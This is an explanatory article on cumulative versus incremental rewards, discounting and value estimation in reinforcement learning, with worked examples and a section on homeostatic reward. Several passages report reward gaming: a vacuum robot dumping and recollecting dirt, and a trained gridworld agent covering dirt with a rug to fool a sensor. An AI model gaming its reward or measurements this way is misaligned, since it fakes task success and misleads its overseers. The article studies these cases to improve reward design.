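# Cumulative and incremental reward in reinforcement learning: how rewards are summed and discounted

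## Rewards, returns and values

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The agent acts in an environment and receives a single number, the reward, after every action. Training changes the agent's behaviour to maximise the sum of these rewards over time. Researchers have used the method on board games and walking robots. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), it has become central to training large language models since InstructGPT applied it at scale in 2022.

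The designer chooses what reward the agent receives at each step and how rewards from different steps combine into the quantity that training maximises. Cumulative reward is the total over many steps. An incremental reward is the change in some quantity since the previous step. For example, an agent that manages a portfolio might receive, each day, the amount by which the portfolio's worth rose or fell. Another designer might reward the agent each day with the portfolio's total worth. The two agents can behave quite differently, although both rewards are calculated from the portfolio's worth.

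### A game with four rooms

In a simple example game, a player walks through a gatehouse, over a bridge, along a corridor and into a vault. In every room the player either goes on or quits, and quitting ends the game with no further points. Going on from the gatehouse earns 2 points, crossing the bridge loses 1, and going through the corridor earns none. In the vault, a fair coin toss decides whether the player gets 10 points or none, and then the game ends.

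The state is the room the player is in. The actions are going on and quitting, and the reward is the number of points from each move, which can be negative. A policy is a rule for choosing actions that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always go on" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin at the bridge and go on everywhere else".

A complete description of such a game, with its states, its actions and the probability of each next state and reward, is a Markov decision process (MDP). Sutton and Barto (2018) explain in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* that "Markov" means the current state must contain everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. In the four-room game, the room alone is enough. But if the odds in the vault depended on whether the player had picked up a key in the gatehouse, the designer would have to make "in the corridor, with the key" and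 "in the corridor, without the key" separate states.

Sutton and Barto also place the calculation of reward outside the agent, even when the hardware for it is inside a robot's own body. The agent may know exactly how its reward is calculated, but it must not be able to change the calculation at will, because the calculation defines the task.

### From rewards to a return

The reward the agent receives at step t is r_t, where t runs from 0 to T−1. Textbooks differ on the index. Sutton and Barto write R_{t+1} for the same reward because it arrives with the next state. A player who goes on in every room and wins the toss collects four rewards: 2, −1, 0 and 10.

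The return is the aggregate of the rewards from a given step onward. In the simplest case it is a plain sum:

G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_{T−1}

For the lucky game, G_0 = 2 − 1 + 0 + 10 = 11. Most tasks involve chance, so the usual objective is the expected return, the average return over all possible outcomes. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the agent's goal as choosing a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards.

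More often the sum is a discounted one. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward's weight once for every step of delay:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + γ³ r_{t+3} + …

With γ = 0.9, the lucky game has a return of 2 − 0.9 + 0 + 0.729 × 10 = 8.39. The return now depends on when each reward arrives. If the same four rewards came in reverse order, the plain sum would still be 11, but the discounted sum would rise to 10.65 because the reward of 10 would come first.

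The discount factor can also change which action is best, because it changes the total value of the same rewards. With γ = 0, only the next reward matters, so a player at the bridge should quit for 0 points rather than cross for −1. The vault, two steps further on, gives an expected 5 points, so crossing is worth −1 + 5γ² to a more patient player. This is positive once γ exceeds about 0.45.

The four-room game always ends, so it is an episodic task, and one run from start to finish is an episode. Controlling a chemical plant is a continuing task because it has no natural last step. Without discounting, an agent that earns 1 point per step forever has an infinite return, and so does an agent that earns 2. Discounting makes the return finite as long as the rewards stay within fixed bounds and γ is below 1. A steady reward of 1 per step then gives a return of 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.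 Average reward per step is another way to score a continuing task. To cover both kinds of task with one formula, Sutton and Barto treat the end of an episode as entry into a final state that the agent never leaves and that gives zero reward at every later step.

Some tasks can be treated as either episodic or continuing. In pole balancing, a cart moves along a track to keep a hinged pole upright. A designer can treat each attempt as an episode and give a reward of +1 for every step without a fall, so that the return is the number of steps the pole stays up. The designer can also let the task continue after each fall, give a reward of −1 for a fall and 0 otherwise, and discount future rewards, so that a later fall reduces the return less. Both returns are highest when the pole stays up as long as possible.

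### Value, and the recursion behind it

A return belongs to a single run. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state under a given policy. Under the policy "always go on", two games are possible from the gatehouse. With γ = 0.9, the lucky game has a return of 8.39, and the unlucky one, with nothing in the vault, has a return of 2 − 0.9 = 1.1. Each has a probability of one half, so the value of the gatehouse is their average, 4.745.

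There is a shorter way to the same figure. Take the discounted sum and pull γ out of every term after the first. What remains inside the brackets is the return from the next step:

G_t = r_t + γ (r_{t+1} + γ r_{t+2} + …) = r_t + γ G_{t+1}

Averaging both sides over what the policy and the environment might do gives the Bellman equation:

V(s_t) = E[ r_t + γ V(s_{t+1}) ]

Today's value equals today's expected reward plus γ times tomorrow's expected value, so we can start at the end of the game and work backwards. The vault is worth 5, the average of 10 and 0. The corridor is worth 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the bridge is worth −1 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 3.05. The gatehouse is worth 2 + 0.9 × 3.05 = 4.745, as before.

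| Room | Reward for going on | Value under "always go on", γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gatehouse | 2 | 4.745 |
| Bridge | −1 | 3.05 |
| Corridor | 0 | 4.5 |
| Vault | 10 or 0, with equal chances | 5 |

The bridge has a positive value although its immediate reward is negative.

To compare actions, one more quantity is useful. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. The advantage is the difference between the two:

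A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose a player tosses a coin at the bridge to decide whether to cross, and always continues elsewhere. Crossing is worth 3.05 and quitting is worth 0, so the bridge has a value of 1.525 under this policy. Crossing therefore has an advantage of +1.525, and quitting has an advantage of −1.525. Many training methods use these advantages directly, making actions with a positive advantage more probable. They could use the raw return of each run instead, but as Yang and colleagues note, it varies a great deal from run to run, and subtracting a learned value reduces this noise.

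Advantage is a marginal quantity that measures how much one action adds to the total the agent could already expect. It can be large even when the immediate reward is zero or negative. When no action in any state has a positive advantage, no single departure from the policy increases the expected total, and the policy is optimal. The policy "always go on" meets this condition in the four-room game at γ = 0.9.

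### Learning a total one step at a time

An agent that does not know the odds in the vault has to learn the values from play. With Monte Carlo methods, it can wait for each game to end, add up the rewards and then correct its estimate for every room it passed through. These methods work, but they are slow when episodes are long, and they cannot be used this way on continuing tasks, which never end.

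The Bellman equation makes the waiting unnecessary. After one move the agent has a reward in hand and an existing estimate for the room it has just entered. Together these give a fresh estimate of what the previous room was worth, and the gap between the fresh estimate and the old one is the temporal-difference error:

δ_t = r_t + γ V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

The agent then moves the old estimate some fraction of the way towards the new one. Suppose all four estimates start at zero and the fraction is one half. In the first game the player wins the 10 points, and the vault's estimate rises to 5. The corridor's estimate stays at 0, because the vault's estimate was still 0 when the player walked in. In the second game the player enters the vault again, and the corridor's estimate rises to 2.25, however the coin lands afterwards. The bridge's estimate has fallen to −0.75 by then, because its updates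 have so far reflected only the toll. In the third game it rises to about 0.14. The prize has affected the estimate of one earlier room with each game, and the agent never had to add up the rewards of a whole game.

Nothing goes missing when the agent works in pieces like this. If the estimates stay fixed during a game, the discounted errors add up exactly to the difference between the return and the first estimate:

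G_0 − V(s_0) = δ_0 + γ δ_1 + γ² δ_2 + …

The identity holds because every estimate after the first appears in the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. In the lucky game, with the correct values from the table, the errors for the first three moves are zero. In the vault the player gets 10 instead of the expected 5, an error of 5. Discounted to the start of the game, that error is 0.729 × 5 = 3.645, which equals 8.39 − 4.745. So if the one-step errors average zero in every state, the estimates of the total are also correct. Sutton and Barto likewise state that a policy's value function is the only solution of its Bellman equation.

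The same terms apply to language models with few changes. In Yang and colleagues' mapping, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the episode is the whole answer. The reward is typically zero until the answer is complete and then a single score, such as 1 for a correct solution. Since answers have a finite length, γ is commonly 1. *Bellman Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that, because there is no reward along the way and the next state is simply the old text plus the new token, the action value of a token is the value of the state it leads to. The token's advantage is then V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), so each token is credited with the change in expected final score, even though the reward comes only at the end. If a half-written proof has a 40 per cent chance of coming out right and the next token raises the chance to 55 per cent,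 that token has an advantage of 0.15.

### The reward hypothesis

All of this assumes that a goal can be written as a sum of rewards. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, from 2004, holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out the conditions the claim needs. Preferences over possible histories, and over gambles between them, must satisfy the four standard axioms of expected-utility theory: they must be complete, transitive and continuous, and mixing two options with the same third one must not change their order. A fifth axiom requires that adding the same event to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that event.

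The fifth axiom allows each step to have a reward that doesn't depend on the whole history, since the factor it describes is the discount factor (which may vary from event to event). Bowling and colleagues point out that with only the first four axioms, a designer could still set each step's reward equal to the change in the utility of the history so far. But this incremental reward may depend on everything that has happened, which no agent or designer with limited memory can keep track of.

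A simple reward cannot express some ordinary tasks. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) give the example of a robot that should go all the way round a grid, either clockwise or anticlockwise. No reward that depends only on the robot's current square and move can give both circuits a higher return than every other fixed policy, because a clockwise step is good only if the robot was already going clockwise. They also proved that, for any finite environment and task, an efficient procedure can decide whether a suitable reward exists and, if so, construct it. Abel has since become more critical of the reward hypothesis, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts it among the dogmas that have shaped the field.

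Most designers first run into trouble when a reward looks reasonable but ranks behaviours wrongly. Sutton and Barto give an exercise in which a robot in a maze receives +1 for escaping and 0 at every other step, with no discounting. The robot does not get better at escaping, because every run that ends in an escape has a return of 1, whether it takes ten steps or ten thousand. With a reward of −1 per step until the exit, the ten-step run has a return of −10 and the longer run −10,000. Sutton and Barto also warn against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, since it might find a way to capture them and still lose the game.

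In both cases the agent does what earns a higher return, and the fault lies in the rewards the designer chose. Abel and colleagues represent the designer as Alice, who has a task in mind, and the agent as Bob, who learns only from the signal she sends him. Alice has to choose the reward at each step so that ranking Bob's possible behaviours by return matches her own ranking.

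## Paying for a level, a change or a running total

A designer can reward an agent for the current level of a quantity or for its latest change, as with the two portfolio agents. A third option is to reward the agent at every step with the running total of everything it has earned so far. All three rewards go up when the agent does well, but they can rank the same two policies in opposite orders, so they are not the same reward on different scales.

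Suppose a tank starts empty and an episode lasts four steps. Policy A pumps in 3 litres at the first step, then nothing. Policy B waits for three steps and pumps in 5 litres at the fourth. If the reward is one point per litre added, A receives 3, 0, 0, 0 and B receives 0, 0, 0, 5.

### What each payment adds up to

One point per litre is an incremental reward, since it equals the change in the tank's level. Without discounting, the changes add up to

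(X_1 − X_0) + (X_2 − X_1) + … + (X_T − X_{T−1}) = X_T − X_0

In this telescoping sum, each level in between appears twice with opposite signs, so only the first and last remain. The agent cannot change the starting level, so the best policy is the one with the highest final level, which here is B, by 5 to 3. A policy that filled the tank to 50 litres and then drained it to 5 would also get 5.

This makes changes a convenient substitute for a single reward at the end. *A Systematization of the Wagner Framework* (2024) describes agents that build a graph, a network of points and lines, in search of a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture. Each graph gets a score, and a score above zero means it is a counterexample. The designer can reward the agent with the score of the finished graph or with the change in score after every move. If the starting graph scores zero, both give the same total.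 The changes also show how much each move contributed, which is useful for temporal-difference methods. Nasrin (2026), in *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning*, also rewards changes, for an agent that edits summaries of the shape of a data set to reduce an error J_t. The rewards J_t − J_{t+1} add up to J_0 − J_T.

The cancellation also works for a function f of the total. *Highly Incremental* (2026) subtracts f(old total) and adds f(new total) whenever a program collects a reward. These changes sum to f(final total) as long as f(0) is zero.

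If the reward after each step is instead the level itself, the return is X_1 + X_2 + … + X_T, the area under a graph of the level over time. A's tank holds 3 litres after every step, for a return of 12. B's tank holds 0, 0, 0 and then 5, for a return of 5. A now has the higher return, although it ends with less water.

The totals change if the program reads the level before each action instead of after it. A then gets 0 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, and B gets 0 because its 5 litres arrive after the last reading.

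With running totals, the agent receives S_t = r_0 + r_1 + … + r_t at step t. The reward from step k is part of S_k and of every later total up to S_{T−1}, so the agent receives it T − k times:

S_0 + S_1 + … + S_{T−1} = T r_0 + (T−1) r_1 + … + 1 · r_{T−1}

A's 3 points count four times and B's 5 points count once, so A wins by 12 to 5. These are the same figures as for levels, because the running total of changes is S_t = X_{t+1} − X_0, the current level minus the starting one. A designer who rewards a running total of changes is therefore rewarding the level, intentionally or not.

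The mistake is easy to make in code, for example by returning a game's displayed score as the reward at every step. It also makes learning harder, because late in an episode most of each running total comes from rewards the agent has already collected. Its current action cannot change those rewards, but they vary from run to run and add noise to the returns. An agent that estimates values also needs the total so far in its state, like the key in the four-room game, because two visits to the same room can now bring different rewards.

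### Matching the payment to the goal

Which of these returns is right depends on the goal. The level is the right reward when the goal is to hold a state, such as keeping a room warm or a pole upright, because the time spent in that state matters. If fish live in the tank, they need water at every step, so 3 litres throughout is better than 5 litres only at the end.

If the water is for putting out a fire after the fourth step, only the final level counts, so the designer should reward changes in the level or give a single reward at the end. Rewarding changes also suits an agent managing a portfolio for an investor who plans to sell on a fixed date. Rewarding the agent for the portfolio's total value every day would favour early gains, and the agent could choose a quick small profit over a slow large one.

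A third kind of goal is to maximize a count, such as the number of parcels a robot delivers. Each delivery should then earn one point when it happens. The number delivered so far is a level, and giving the robot that number as its reward at every step would make a parcel delivered in the first of 100 steps count 100 times as much as one delivered in the last. A designer who wants parcels early can deliberately choose how much more to reward early deliveries.

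Rewarding each event is the same as rewarding the change in a count of those events if the count only goes up, but the two differ when the agent can undo what it has done.

### Gains that the agent can recreate

Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, describe a robot that vacuums a floor and is scored on the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. The measure is plausible, but a clever agent could get a good score by bringing in a load of dirt each morning and quickly cleaning it up. The designer really wants a clean floor, but Russell and Norvig point out that this is harder to determine than the weight of the dirt collected. In a version from University of Minnesota course slides, the robot dumps the dirt it has collected and sucks it up again.

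Suppose the floor starts with 5 units of dirt and the episode has eleven steps. One robot collects the dirt at the first step and then rests, for a return of 5. Another alternates between collecting the dirt and dumping it. It collects the dirt six times, for a return of 30, but its floor is dirty almost half the time.

Rewarding the net change removes the gain from dumping and recollecting. Dumping 5 units now loses 5 points, and collecting them again earns 5, so the second robot's return is 5 − 5 + 5 − … + 5 = 5, the same as the first robot's. Repeating the cycle is now exactly as good as resting, and any small penalty for movement or electricity use makes it worse.

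The subtraction only works if the designer leaves no gaps between the periods measured. A robot that brings in dirt before the morning's first reading lowers the starting level of cleanliness, which makes the day's improvement look larger. To prevent this, the designer has to measure each day's change from the last reading of the day before.

Rewarding the level also avoids the cycle, and it is closer to the goal here because people walk on the floor all day. Slides from Drake University compare a reward of one point per square cleaned with a reward of one point per clean square per time step, minus one per move. In the Minnesota slides, the robot loses 50 points for each dirty room and 1 point for moving, over 100 actions. Under either level reward, a robot loses points for every step that dirt it has dumped stays on the floor.

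Some incremental rewards count increases in a variable but ignore decreases. *SDGym* (2023), a library that turns simulations of systems such as economies into reinforcement learning environments, can reward an agent with either the change in a variable or a simplified version that gives 1 for any rise and 0 otherwise. Under the simplified version, a policy that alternately raises and lowers the variable by 1 earns 5 points in ten steps, while one that raises it by 10 in one step and holds it there earns 1 point. Rewarding the actual change would give them 0 and 10 points. *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Exploring BSM Model Spaces* (2024), on a search for new theories of particle physics, raises a similar concern about its own reward for improvement. Different routes to the same theory could earn very different amounts, and an agent might collect reward by taking small steps around theories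 it already knows to be good.

An agent rewarded for the change in a measurement can still exploit errors in that measurement. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained an agent on a floor of 25 cells, with four dirty cells and a bin. A sensor counted the cells that did not look dirty, and the agent received the change in that count, plus a small guidance reward for approaching the dirt or the bin. The agent could carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug. After 500 episodes of training, its policy covered two cells and brought nothing to the bin, with a sensor score of 23 out of a possible 24. Covering dirt raises the count just as removing it does, and the agent had no reason to lift the rug again, so the count did not fall later and cancel the gain. The experiment used one fixed layout, but the outcome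 has a simple cause, since covering dirt takes one action and delivering it to the bin takes many.

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *ViStep-RL*, prove that among rewards that depend only on the levels before and after a step, only changes in some function of the level add up to zero over every sequence of levels that ends where it began. Suppose F(φ, ψ), the reward for a step from level φ to level ψ, meets this condition. The rewards for going from 0 to φ and back must cancel, so F(φ, 0) = −F(0, φ). The rewards for going from 0 to φ, then to ψ and back to 0 must also cancel, so F(φ, ψ) = F(0, ψ) − F(0, φ), which is the change in the function F(0, x) as x goes from φ to ψ. Rewarding the level itself doesn't meet the condition, because an agent that stays at a nonzero level φ receives φ again at every step.

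### A trained agent with each reward

Chen and colleagues also tested the two rewards on a trained model. Their agent views a series of images, each of which disappears when the next one comes, so it must save what it will need later. A checking program splits each task into subgoals, such as reading a word or storing it with its source, and calculates the share that valid evidence supports. The agent never sees the subgoals.

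In one version, the agent received the change in that share after each action. In the other, which Chen and colleagues call cumulative, it received the current share after each action. Both versions used the same small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and the same amount of training. The agent rewarded for changes fully completed 25.8 per cent of 500 test tasks, and the other agent completed 22.6 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from 1.0 to 5.6 points. On 200 further tasks, the agents completed 31 and 24 respectively, or 15.5 and 12.0 per cent.

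A third agent received no progress reward, only penalties for errors. It completed 23.8 per cent of the 500 tasks, slightly more than the agent with the cumulative reward. It also had the highest average share of subgoals completed on those tasks, 54.1 per cent against 51.8 for the agent rewarded for changes, which is hard to explain if rewarding progress simply gives an agent better guidance.

Part of the gap may come from the training method, which makes an action more likely if its reward is positive and less likely if it is negative. The cumulative reward is the current share of subgoals completed, which is never negative, so an action that achieves nothing can still get a positive reward and become more likely. A method that compares whole returns might produce a smaller or larger gap.

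Rewarding the level of progress at each step can favor an unfinished run over a finished one. Suppose a task has five equally weighted subgoals, the last of which is the answer, and an episode has five steps. One agent completes the first four subgoals in the first step but never answers, so its level stays at 0.8. Another completes one subgoal per step and finishes. Rewarding levels gives the unfinished run 5 × 0.8 = 4 and the finished run 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 1 = 3. Rewarding changes gives them 0.8 and 1. The example requires the unfinished run to be much faster. Even when levels are rewarded, an agent that has completed four subgoals still gains by answering, unless the answer ends the episode and stops further rewards.

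Measurement errors also add up differently. Suppose the checking program overstates progress by 0.1 from the second step of a hundred-step episode to the end. Rewarding changes in progress counts this error once, when it first appears, so the return is too high by 0.1, while rewarding the level at each step counts it 99 times, so the return is too high by 9.9. In a fixed-length episode, an error that is the same under every policy would do no harm, because it would raise all the returns equally, but an error that the agent can cause does harm.

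### What discounting changes

With a discount factor, the timing of a change matters again. A's return is still 3, since its reward comes at the first step, but B's falls to 5γ³. The two are equal when γ³ = 0.6, or γ ≈ 0.843. Below that value A has the higher return, and above it B does. At γ = 0.9, for example, B's return is 3.645. Nasrin warns that incremental rewards do not telescope exactly under discounting, and *A Systematization of the Wagner Framework* notes that it is difficult to design a discounted reward that reliably leads to a counterexample.

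The sum is easy to work out for a task that never ends. All the sums below run from t = 0 onward.

Σ γ^t (X_{t+1} − X_t) = Σ γ^t X_{t+1} − Σ γ^t X_t

The last sum starts with X_0, and everything after that is γ times the sum before it:

Σ γ^t X_t = X_0 + γ Σ γ^t X_{t+1}

Putting this into the first line gives

Σ γ^t (X_{t+1} − X_t) = −X_0 + (1−γ) Σ γ^t X_{t+1}

The left side is the return of an agent rewarded for changes. The right side is the return of an agent rewarded for levels, multiplied by a positive constant, minus a starting level that no policy can affect. So in an endless task with γ below 1, all policies rank the same under both rewards. For example, if A's tank stays at 3 litres forever, its discounted levels at γ = 0.9 add up to 30. A tenth of that is 3, which is its return from changes.

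This holds only if the level stays within fixed bounds, or at least grows slowly enough for the sums to be finite. If a portfolio grows by 5 per cent a step and γ = 0.99, the discounted sum of its levels is infinite.

The factor 1−γ also matters when the reward has a second part. Suppose a heater raises comfort from 0 to 1 for as long as it runs, and its electricity use subtracts 0.5 points per step. An agent rewarded for the level of comfort gains a net 0.5 points at every step by keeping the heater on. If the agent is instead rewarded for the change in comfort, it gets 1 point once, when comfort rises, but still loses 0.5 points at every step. At γ = 0.99, its discounted return from leaving the heater on forever is 1 − 0.5/0.01 = −49, so it leaves the heater off. To replace a level with a change and keep the same balance between comfort and electricity use, the designer must multiply the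 change by 1/(1−γ), which is 100 here.

For running totals the calculation is similar. The agent receives the reward from step k at step k and at every later step. If the payments never stop, its total weight is

γ^k + γ^{k+1} + γ^{k+2} + … = γ^k / (1−γ)

This is the ordinary discounted weight, γ^k, divided by 1−γ, which is the same for every k. The return from running totals is therefore the ordinary return divided by 1−γ, and the ranking of policies does not change. A designer who mistakenly uses running totals as the reward in an endless task gets much larger returns but the same best policy.

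An end at step T breaks this equivalence. The payments for step k then stop after step T−1, and the weight becomes

γ^k + γ^{k+1} + … + γ^{T−1} = (γ^k − γ^T) / (1−γ)

As γ approaches 1, this weight approaches T − k, its value without discounting. In the four-step example with γ = 0.9, the first step has a weight of 3.439 and the last has 0.729, so A wins again.

| What the agent receives | A | B |
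|---|---|---|
| Changes, no discounting | 3 | 5 |
| Running totals, no discounting | 12 | 5 |
| Changes, γ = 0.9 | 3 | 3.645 |
| Running totals, γ = 0.9, four steps | 10.317 | 3.645 |
| Running totals, γ = 0.9, for ever | 30 | 36.45 |

The mistake disappears if the episode continues long enough after the last gain. With no further pumping, B overtakes A in episodes of at least eleven steps when γ = 0.9, and at least eight steps without discounting.

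The identity for levels and changes needs a correction in a finite episode too. The changes add up to

−X_0 + (1−γ)(X_1 + γ X_2 + … + γ^{T−1} X_T) + γ^T X_T

The extra term equals what the agent would get if the final level lasted forever. An agent rewarded for changes therefore behaves as if the tank stays at its last level after the episode ends, while one rewarded for levels gets nothing for what happens afterwards.

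Discounting also makes cycles affect the return again, though only slightly. If an agent pumps in a litre and lets it out at the next step, it earns 1 − γ, or 0.1 points at γ = 0.9, which is in effect a reward for one step at the higher level. The vacuum robot that dumps 5 units and collects them again loses a little, for the same reason. To make cycles earn exactly nothing, a designer can multiply the new level by γ before subtracting the old one, as potential-based shaping does.

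### Reward as the reduction of a need

In biology, the link between levels and changes supports a theory of why animals find food and warmth rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from the fact that animals must keep variables such as body temperature and blood glucose near an ideal value, the setpoint. They define the drive D as the distance of the body's current state H from the setpoint. The reward for an outcome, such as a meal, is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

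r_t = D(H_t) − D(H_{t+1})

The value of an outcome then depends on the animal's condition. Suppose the drive is the square of the animal's water deficit, and a drink supplies 2 units. At a deficit of 5, the drink is worth 25 − 9 = 16. At a deficit of 2 it is worth 4, and at a deficit of 0 it overshoots the setpoint and is worth −4. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the same rule to the appetite for salt.

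Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal which maximises its discounted rewards also minimises its discounted deviations from the setpoint. Their proof is the level-change identity with X = −D. For any path that ends at the setpoint, where the drive is zero, the discounted rewards equal

D_0 − (1−γ)(D_1 + γ D_2 + γ² D_3 + …)

The starting drive D_0 is fixed, so the largest return belongs to the path with the smallest discounted deviations.

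The condition that the path ends at the setpoint is necessary, as two two-step paths with γ = 0.9 show. Both start from a drive of 10. On the first path, the drive falls to 0 and then rises to 5. On the second, it falls to 8 and then to 0. The discounted deviations sum to 4.5 and 8, so the first path is better for the body over these two steps. But its rewards of 10 and −5 have a discounted sum of only 5.5, compared with 9.2 for the second path. The rankings differ because the finite episode adds the term γ^T X_T, which vanishes only when the animal ends at the setpoint.

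The proof also requires γ below 1. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the initial drive D_0 minus the final drive, whatever happens in between. An animal that starts at a drive of 10 and ends at the setpoint gets 10 whether it goes straight there or first lets its drive rise to 20, even if a drive of 20 would kill it. With γ = 0.9, an animal that reaches the setpoint at once still gets 10. One that stays at a drive of 10 for two steps and recovers at the third gets 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, and one that rises to 20, stays there for a step and then recovers gets −10 + 0 + 0.81 × 20 = 6.2.

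Keramati and Gutkin illustrate this with an hour's walk over hills from a drop-off point to a pick-up point, where height stands for the drive. A walker who gives more weight to the near future goes downhill quickly and stays at the bottom as long as possible. With equal weights, the summed changes in height depend only on the two end points, because climbs and descents cancel. Keramati and Gutkin say this of the summed height, but that sum still depends on the route.

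Whether the reward is a level or a change matters for their larger claim that the need for stability explains why animals discount future rewards. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) repeats that the proof of optimality requires discounting, but this is true only because the reward is a change. An animal that received −D at every step over a fixed period would minimise its total deviation without discounting. So the argument shows that discounting is necessary if the brain computes reward as a reduction in drive, not that every animal with a setpoint must discount.

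Keramati and Gutkin also write that their results hold for any form of discounting, including hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight falls steeply at first and more slowly later. A quick return to the setpoint is still better under any weights that decrease over time. However, if the weight at step t is w_t, the total discounted reward is w_0 D_0 minus the sum of the deviations D_{t+1}, each weighted by w_t − w_{t+1}. These differences are proportional to the original weights only if each weight is the same fraction of the one before, as with a constant γ. Otherwise, the path with the highest discounted reward need not have the lowest total deviation when deviations are discounted with the same weights.

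The theory accounts for behaviour that a simple response to need does not. In experiments with ethanol injections, which lower body temperature, animals that received a signal before each injection cooled less and less over eight days. When the signal came without an injection on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin reproduced the learning in a simulation where the agent could produce heat in response to the signal. This result also depends on discounting. Suppose an injection lowers body temperature by 2 degrees, and the temperature recovers four steps later. The plain sum of the changes is −2 + 2 = 0, so the agent would gain nothing by preventing the drop. At γ = 0.9, the sum is −2 + 0.6561 × 2, or about −0.69, and a response that halves the drop also halves the loss.

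Such an agent will also move away from the setpoint if that reduces later deviations. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of fever, since a higher temperature helps the body clear an infection. A designer who copies the scheme for a machine should check whether deviations in both directions are equally bad. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) notes that a drive based only on distance gives a sated agent a reason to return to the edge of hunger, and proposes an objective that counts only the deficit.

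In Keramati and Gutkin's account of overeating, very palatable food adds a fixed bonus to the reward for reducing drive, however full the animal is. With a squared drive, a bonus of 4 for each portion of 2 units has the same effect as raising the setpoint by 1 unit. In their simulation, an agent with such food ate more than one with ordinary food, and its internal state settled above the true setpoint. The agent receives the bonus for the event of eating, with no matching penalty when its body uses up the food.

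## Choosing a discount factor or an average

In the tank example, the policy with the higher return changed when γ crossed 0.843. The discount factor is therefore part of the task a designer sets, just like the rewards. A designer can also drop discounting and score the agent by its average reward per step. For a machine that runs for years, the average is usually closer to what its owner wants, but it is harder to learn. Researchers disagree about whether γ belongs in the goal.

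### What the discount factor does

Discounting keeps the return of an endless task finite and lets a program solve the Bellman equation by repeated updates. Each update replaces every state's value estimate with the reward plus γ times the estimate for the next state. If two sets of estimates differ by at most d in any state, they differ by at most γd after both are updated, because the rewards are the same in both.

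Mathematicians call such an update a contraction. Because the gap keeps shrinking, every starting estimate leads to the same final values. Cutting the error to a thousandth takes at most 66 rounds of updates at γ = 0.9, 688 at γ = 0.99 and about 6,900 at γ = 0.999. The matching update for average reward is not a contraction and may have several solutions, as Grand-Clément and Petrik note in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023).

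Discounting rewards by γ is equivalent to counting every reward in full but ending the task with probability 1−γ after each step. The agent then reaches step t with probability γ^t, so its expected total reward is r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + …, which is the discounted return. At γ = 0.99, the agent acts as if each step had a 1 per cent chance of being its last.

A task that ends with probability 1−γ at each step lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average. This number is called the effective horizon, and at γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, since the first 100 steps carry 63 per cent of the total weight and the first 300 carry 95 per cent. A reward 500 steps away counts for about 0.7 per cent of its size.

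### Matching γ to the length of a step

The discount factor applies per step, but designers usually think in seconds or years. *Stabilization Learning* (2026), which connects control theory with machine learning, multiplies a cost delayed by τ by e^(−βτ), where β is the discount rate. A step of length Δ therefore has a discount factor of γ = e^(−βΔ).

Suppose a robot chooses one action a second with γ = 0.99, and the designer speeds it up to ten actions a second. The discount factor should rise to 0.99^(1/10), or about 0.999. If it stays at 0.99, the horizon falls from 100 seconds to 10. A reward for a level, such as one point for each second the robot stays upright, should also shrink to a tenth of a point per step. A reward for a change needs no correction, because the changes over ten short steps add up to the change over one long step.

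Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, calculates that a program that sets a price every half hour with γ = 0.99 gives profit a year away a weight of about 10^−77, or about 10^−20 with two-hour steps. To weight next year's profit at 95 per cent of today's, a half-hourly program would need γ ≈ 0.999997, a horizon of about 340,000 steps. Frick trained the pricing agents on average profit instead, warning that a γ too close to 1 causes numerical problems. The same arithmetic applies to a language model when each token of its reasoning counts as a step.

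### When a larger γ reverses the choice

Suppose an agent must choose between two loops. The short loop takes one step and pays 1 point each time. The long loop takes five steps and pays 0, 0, 0, 0 and then 6, an average of 1.2 per step. If the agent repeats its choice for ever, the returns are

short loop: 1/(1−γ)

long loop: 6γ⁴/(1−γ⁵)

Multiplying both by 1−γ⁵ shows that the long loop is better when 6γ⁴ > 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴, which simplifies to 5γ⁴ > 1 + γ + γ² + γ³. This holds when γ is above about 0.916.

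| γ | Return from the short loop | Return from the long loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.61 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 21.60 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 117.60 |

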